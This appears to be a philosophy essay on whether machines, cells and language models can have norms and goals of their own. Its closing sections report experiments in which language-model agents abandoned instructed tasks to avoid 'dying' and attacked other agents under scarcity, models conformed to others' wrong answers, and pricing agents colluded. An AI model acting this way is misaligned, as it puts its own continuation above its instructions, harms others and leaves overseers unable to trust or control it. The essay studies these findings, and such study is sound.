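That claim seems too strong. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point for each parcel, and delivering an extra parcel would overheat its motor by 5 degrees. If the designer deducts 0.1 points per degree, the robot gains half a point by delivering the parcel. If the designer deducts 1 point per degree, it loses 4 points. The temperature at which the motor burns out is a fact about the motor, but the designer decides how much that temperature affects the robot's behaviour. This is the dissociation problem again,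 with a designer connecting the norm to the behaviour.

### When does a variable matter to a machine?

Calling a variable "energy" or "pain" doesn't show that it matters to the system. Yin and Wu (2026), in *Generative models of living development*, propose four requirements for what they call a functional concern. The variable must help to maintain the organisation that lets the system work, constrain what the system does in several areas of activity, make the system vulnerable when someone disturbs it, and remain open to change through the system's own history. Here is how three cases seem to do:

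| Requirement | A number labelled "energy" in a simple program | The battery of a mobile robot | The energy supply of a bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps keep the system working | Only if the programmer makes it | Yes | Yes |
| Constrains several areas of activity | Only if the programmer makes it | Yes: moving, sensing and computing | Yes: growing, repairing and swimming |
| Makes the system vulnerable | Only if the programmer makes it | Yes: the robot stops | Yes: the cell dies |
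| Can change through the system's history | If the program learns | If the robot learns to manage it | Yes |

Keeping a robot's battery charged counts surprisingly well as a goal of the robot's own. If a designer told the robot to avoid its charger, something would go wrong for the robot, because it would soon be unable to do anything. Yin and Wu add that meeting the requirements for having such a goal doesn't show that a system feels anything.

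Still, running out of energy threatens a bacterium's existence but only a robot's activity. A robot with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for a year and work again after someone charges it. A bacterium that runs out of energy at room temperature can no longer repair itself and falls apart. It can survive freezing, but only because the cold slows its decay as well as its metabolism. People who ground norms in self-maintenance will think this difference is decisive. But on the view that habits have norms of their own, what a robot does could matter too, if its activities maintained one another.

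### Curiosity and self-chosen goals

Set points make the designer's influence easy to see, so some researchers let programs choose their own goals. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) distinguishes whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the criteria come from the system. A program that learns to label photographs from people's labels can't evaluate its own behaviour. A controller that steers towards a target can measure its distance from the target at each moment, and a reinforcement learner can also judge an action by its much later consequences. But in all three cases someone else supplies the criteria.

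Curiosity rewards are an attempt to change this. One common version rewards a program for getting better at predicting what will happen. If its average error in predicting where a block will go falls from 10 to 6, it earns a reward of 4, so it keeps pushing blocks. When its predictions stop improving, the reward stops, and it moves on to something it can still learn about. It wouldn't spend long on television static, because its predictions there would never improve.

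A program can also turn the outcome of a failed attempt into a goal. If a robot arm pushes a disc toward one spot and the disc stops at another, the program can treat the attempt as a success at reaching the second spot, and learn from it how to push the disc there.

Nobody chose the block or the second spot in advance, but the designer did decide that better predictions are good and that positions of the disc can be goals. She could instead have rewarded the program for avoiding anything it couldn't already predict, and it would have run just as well. Rafiee and Sutton consider such methods a step towards agents with their own standards, but conclude that no system yet has norms that arise from its own organisation.

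Natural selection presumably made children curious. If an outside origin makes a goal derived, then no organism has goals of its own, which is a good reason not to define derived norms by their origin. The organisational account instead classifies a norm by what depends on it now. A child who never learned anything would soon be doing badly by the standards of her own body, whereas a program that stops exploring only gets a lower score on a measure its designer told it to increase.

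### Cells made in the laboratory

Chemists start from the opposite end. They try to make something that maintains itself, and worry about its behaviour later.

The boundary is the easy part of building an agent. Fatty acids in water can form closed membranes, called vesicles, without a cell's help. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) liken micelles, which are smaller clusters of similar molecules, to flames because both appear spontaneously wherever conditions are right. But a vesicle that has merely formed isn't yet doing anything to maintain itself.

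In 2001 Pier Luigi Luisi and colleagues described vesicles that came closer. One reaction turned oleic anhydride, which also drives the swimming oil droplets, into new membrane material, and a second reaction destroyed membrane material. The vesicles multiplied when the first reaction was faster, disappeared when the second was faster, and kept a steady population when the two balanced. Their chemistry therefore determined the conditions under which they could exist. But the chemists set the balance by what they added to the water, and the vesicles did nothing to restore it.

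Other researchers fill a vesicle with parts of real cells, namely genes and the machinery that bacteria use to make proteins. Some of these vesicles make enzymes that produce a little membrane lipid. Others make a channel that *E. coli* uses as a safety valve. It opens when swelling stretches the membrane, and lets some of the contents out before the cell bursts. This is a small piece of regulation, triggered by the same swelling that threatens the vesicle. However, such vesicles typically stop working within hours, because they can't rebuild the machinery that makes their proteins.

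The most complete built cells were made from existing ones. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California reported a bacterium with only 473 genes. They had shortened the genome of an existing species, made the shortened version chemically, and put it into a living cell of a related species, which then grew and divided under the new genome's control.

The researchers had to find out by experiment which genes this cell needed, because their first design, based on what biologists already knew about its genes, didn't produce a living cell. They kept 149 genes whose functions they didn't know. A designer can set a robot to treat 20 per cent charge as low, but these researchers had to discover what was bad for their cell. The cell's norms are its own by the test of the opposite choice, because if the researchers had wanted it to live without one of the genes it needs, it would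 still have died.

Whether it counts as a *built* agent is less clear, because the researchers mostly copied a genome that evolution had produced, and a living cell supplied the first membrane and metabolism. The resulting cell also does little to follow its norms, since it lives in a rich broth and can't swim. But it does at least show that something can be extensively designed and still have norms of its own.

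### Language models

Nobody designed language models to maintain themselves. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Barandiaran and Almendros examined ChatGPT and similar systems against the three conditions for agency.

They thought it was hard even to say what the individual would be. The text the model processes changes from one conversation to the next. The network that processes it stays the same whatever it writes, because its parameters don't change after training. The chips would run a different program just as readily. None of these maintains the others, and people keep them all going.

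The norms also come from outside the model. Its developers chose the measure that the first stage of training reduces, which is the difference between the word the model predicts and the word in the text. Barandiaran and Almendros also saw a sign of missing norms in how the model handled mistakes. It could often find an error in its answer if asked to look, but otherwise it carried on.

Barandiaran and Almendros thought that language models partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. A model needs a prompt to start and by itself has no memory of earlier conversations. But each word it generates becomes part of the input for the next, so it affects its own later activity. Developers strengthen this effect by adding stored notes, planning steps, tools such as web browsers, and other models that check the work. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model without these additions to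 the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals.

"Transforming Agency" (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) concludes that language models are automata, which carry out long sequences of operations without supervision but don't define their own identity or norms. It calls ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". ChatGPT's output has the structure of purposeful behaviour because people with purposes wrote the text it learned from.

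Some of the evidence for this conclusion is now out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros warned that errors could build up when no human was watching, and reported that agents still scored far below people in tests. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete 50 steps without an error only about 36 per cent of the time. But an agent can also correct its errors. By late 2026, agents based on language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They run the code they have written and rewrite it when it fails, often without anyone telling them to check. They also keep notes between sessions, so the whole agent has a memory even if the model inside it doesn't.

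This considerably strengthens the case for interactional asymmetry and removes the argument that such systems can't recognise failure. Barandiaran and Rama require a goal to shape an action at the start, guide it along the way and make a difference at the end. An agent that repairs a program until it passes its tests seems to meet all three requirements. On their account, it still lacks a network of further goals that leads back to maintaining its own way of life. Its reasons for repairing the program soon lead back to somebody's request instead.

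So competent pursuit of a goal doesn't show where the goal came from. If the developers had trained the same network to write faulty code, it would have run on the same chips just as reliably. Admittedly, they would soon have replaced it, so the model has to be useful to continue existing. A dairy cow also has to be useful to stay alive, but being useless is bad for her because the farmer will have her killed, and death is already bad for her by the standards of her own body. We would still need a reason to think that replacement is bad for the model.

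### Does a goal of one's own require life?

Some theorists think no improvement in such systems could give them goals of their own. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, start from the difficulty of deciding what matters. A porpoise and a paramecium, a single-celled swimmer, both live in water. Water is like syrup at the paramecium's size, so the paramecium has to drill through it, whereas the porpoise needs a shape that water flows past easily. Organisms live in what Jaeger and colleagues call a large world, where almost anything could turn out to matter and few problems are well defined. An algorithm works in a small world, because its symbols and rules determine in advance what it can take into account.

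Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Before an organism can reason about a problem, it must pick out what is relevant.
2. What is relevant depends on what is good or bad for it, and so on goals of its own.
3. Such goals come from the way organisms make and maintain themselves. At a minimum, the right thing to do is whatever keeps the organism alive.
4. Real motivation comes from precariousness, since only something that could cease to exist has to act in order to continue.
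5. Algorithms, and the machines that run them, have only purposes that somebody imposed on them.

If the first two steps are meant to show that algorithms can't pick out what is relevant, present-day agents make that hard to believe. Someone can ask an agent why a website is slow, and it will work out which of several thousand files matter. Jaeger and colleagues could say that the agent only mimics a sense of relevance taken from human writing. But then no achievement would count against their view, and the argument would have to rest on precariousness.

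Precariousness is the better argument, though it doesn't obviously exclude everything with a computer in it. A simulated calculator does calculate, but self-maintenance seems more like a storm, which makes nothing wet when it is simulated. A simulated cell that repairs its membrane does nothing to keep the computer running. But a robot that had to keep making and replacing its own parts to avoid falling apart would actually be maintaining itself, even if a computer controlled its movements. Jaeger and colleagues define machines as algorithms and the physical things that implement them, so it's unclear what they should say about this robot.

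Soto and Sonnenschein go further and hold that only cells can have minimal agency. They exclude viruses, which can't do anything without a host cell. They doubt that machines could ever qualify, for two reasons.

The first is history. Every organism we know came from an earlier organism, while a flame can start without an earlier flame. But the first cells can't have come from earlier cells. If having norms required a history of reproduction, those cells would have had no norms, even though a torn membrane would have destroyed them just as it destroys a bacterium today.

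The second is material. We can make a hammer from wood or steel, and run the same software on different computers, but Soto and Sonnenschein think that a living thing's function can't be separated from its particular material. They conclude that agency can't be separated from the material of living things either. Yet they also mention ice fish. Most fish carry oxygen mainly in red blood cells, but ice fish have none and carry it dissolved in their blood, so different materials can do the same job. The change altered what the fish need, since they depend on cold water that holds plenty of oxygen. This suggests that material helps determine *which* norms something has, but not that only one kind of material can support norms.

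Functionalists reply that a system's organisation matters, whatever its material. They define mental states by what they do, so a belief that it will rain is whatever leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that this view makes it difficult to deny agency to language models. The models can draw the inference about the umbrella, and it shouldn't matter that they have no arm to pick it up. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described such systems as having agency without intelligence, because they can act without outside control.

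Barandiaran and Almendros object that this makes agents too common, since not everything a system outputs is an action. But most of their case is functionalist in a broad sense. They fault language models for lacking an organisation in which the system's activity maintains the system and thereby creates norms. Nothing in the definition of agency requires that organisation to be made of biological material, and they even allow that a network of habits could have it. So a functionalist can accept their conclusion about today's language models without accepting Soto and Sonnenschein's conclusion about machines in general. This position seems the most defensible, because we know of no built system outside biology that maintains itself as a cell does, but we have no good argument that there couldn't be one.

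### Two proposals from 2026

Rafiee and Sutton want to bring artificial agents closer to this organisation. They think reinforcement learning already shares something with the enactive view, because the agent learns from its own actions rather than from a fixed set of examples. They would like agents whose sensing depends more closely on acting, whose bodies shape what they can learn, and whose standards come from maintaining themselves.

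They don't say how to build such an agent, and they ask whether it would have to maintain its battery, its hardware or its learned competence. Competence is the most interesting of these. Artificial neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. A program that had to keep practising its skills to remain able to learn would have something to lose, which its own activity would help preserve. This would resemble a web of habits more than a metabolism. The designer might not need to list which skills to keep, but she would still have supplied the machinery that made forgetting a danger.

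Yin and Wu think researchers usually start too late, with a finished controller and a task. They want to study how things come to matter to a system as it develops. The same approaching hand can mean warmth, play or capture to a young rat, depending on how human hands have treated it before. In their first experiment, particular people gave one-month-old male rats positive, negative or ordinary treatment for three weeks, and the rats' behaviour was tested afterwards. For artificial systems, they suggest looking for whatever connects a cue with a concern, and changing it. The cue should then matter to the system in a different way, while the system can still detect it as well as before.

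This would be a good test of whether a system's history has shaped what it responds to. It couldn't show by itself that the norms are the system's own, because language models also owe their responses to a long history of training. The rat differs because the hand can injure it, whatever it has learned about hands. Yin and Wu accept this, since they trace the force of a concern to how a system maintains itself now.

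### How strongly can a system pursue a goal that isn't its own?

Derived goals need not be weak or easy to overrule. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, agree that language models have no metabolism and no stake in their own continuation. But they define stakes behaviourally, so that a system has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is affected or threatened. By this definition, a language model can act as if something mattered to it. Some stakes come from the prompt, such as an instruction to score as many points as possible, and last only as long as the prompt does. Others come from training and persist across conversations. Anagnou and Salge call these emulated stakes.

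Emulated stakes can be hard to foresee because nobody put them there on purpose. In one experiment that Anagnou and Salge describe, a model read the same wrong answer from several imaginary participants before answering a question it normally got right. In many cases it switched to the wrong answer. Another experiment used questions with no right answer, so agreeing with the others couldn't make the model more accurate. Five of the six models still conformed more when a person would worry about other people's reactions, such as when the vote was public. The models had no reputation to lose, but they had learned from text written by people who did.

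Something similar can happen with survival. In a simulation, Masumori and Ikegami gave language-model agents a prompt stating that they would die and disappear from the world if their energy fell below zero. It included no instruction to avoid this. When a task required crossing a lethal zone, many agents abandoned it. With GPT-4o and several other models, only 33 per cent complied. When food was extremely scarce, agents based on the strongest models attacked others at rates that peaked above 80 per cent. Anagnou and Salge consider this weaker evidence than the experiments on conformity. They think the models predict actions that avoid death because death has bad associations in the text the models learned from. They don't consider this a survival instinct, since such an instinct evolved to keep an organism alive.

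Unlike a bacterium swimming away from a toxin, these agents had nothing to lose, yet they refused tasks they had been instructed to do. Whose goal it is therefore tells us little about how strongly a system pursues it, and vice versa. A kitten has needs of its own but can do almost nothing about them. An agent with only derived goals can pursue them for days. It can also act against its makers' wishes, because they may have specified the goal badly or unknowingly trained in another one.

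Simple programs can do this too. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment in which reinforcement learners set prices in a simulated market. The learners came to keep prices above the competitive level and to start a temporary price war to punish any program that undercut the others. Their designer had programmed each one only to increase a particular number, not to collude.

Soto and Sonnenschein conclude that any harm from AI is "totally attributable" to the people who design and use it. That may be a reasonable view of who is to blame, although it is harder to apply when the designers couldn't have foreseen what the system would do. But it doesn't help us predict the system's behaviour. For that, we have to find out which goals the system pursues and how it responds to obstacles, and we can study both without first deciding whether the goals are its own.
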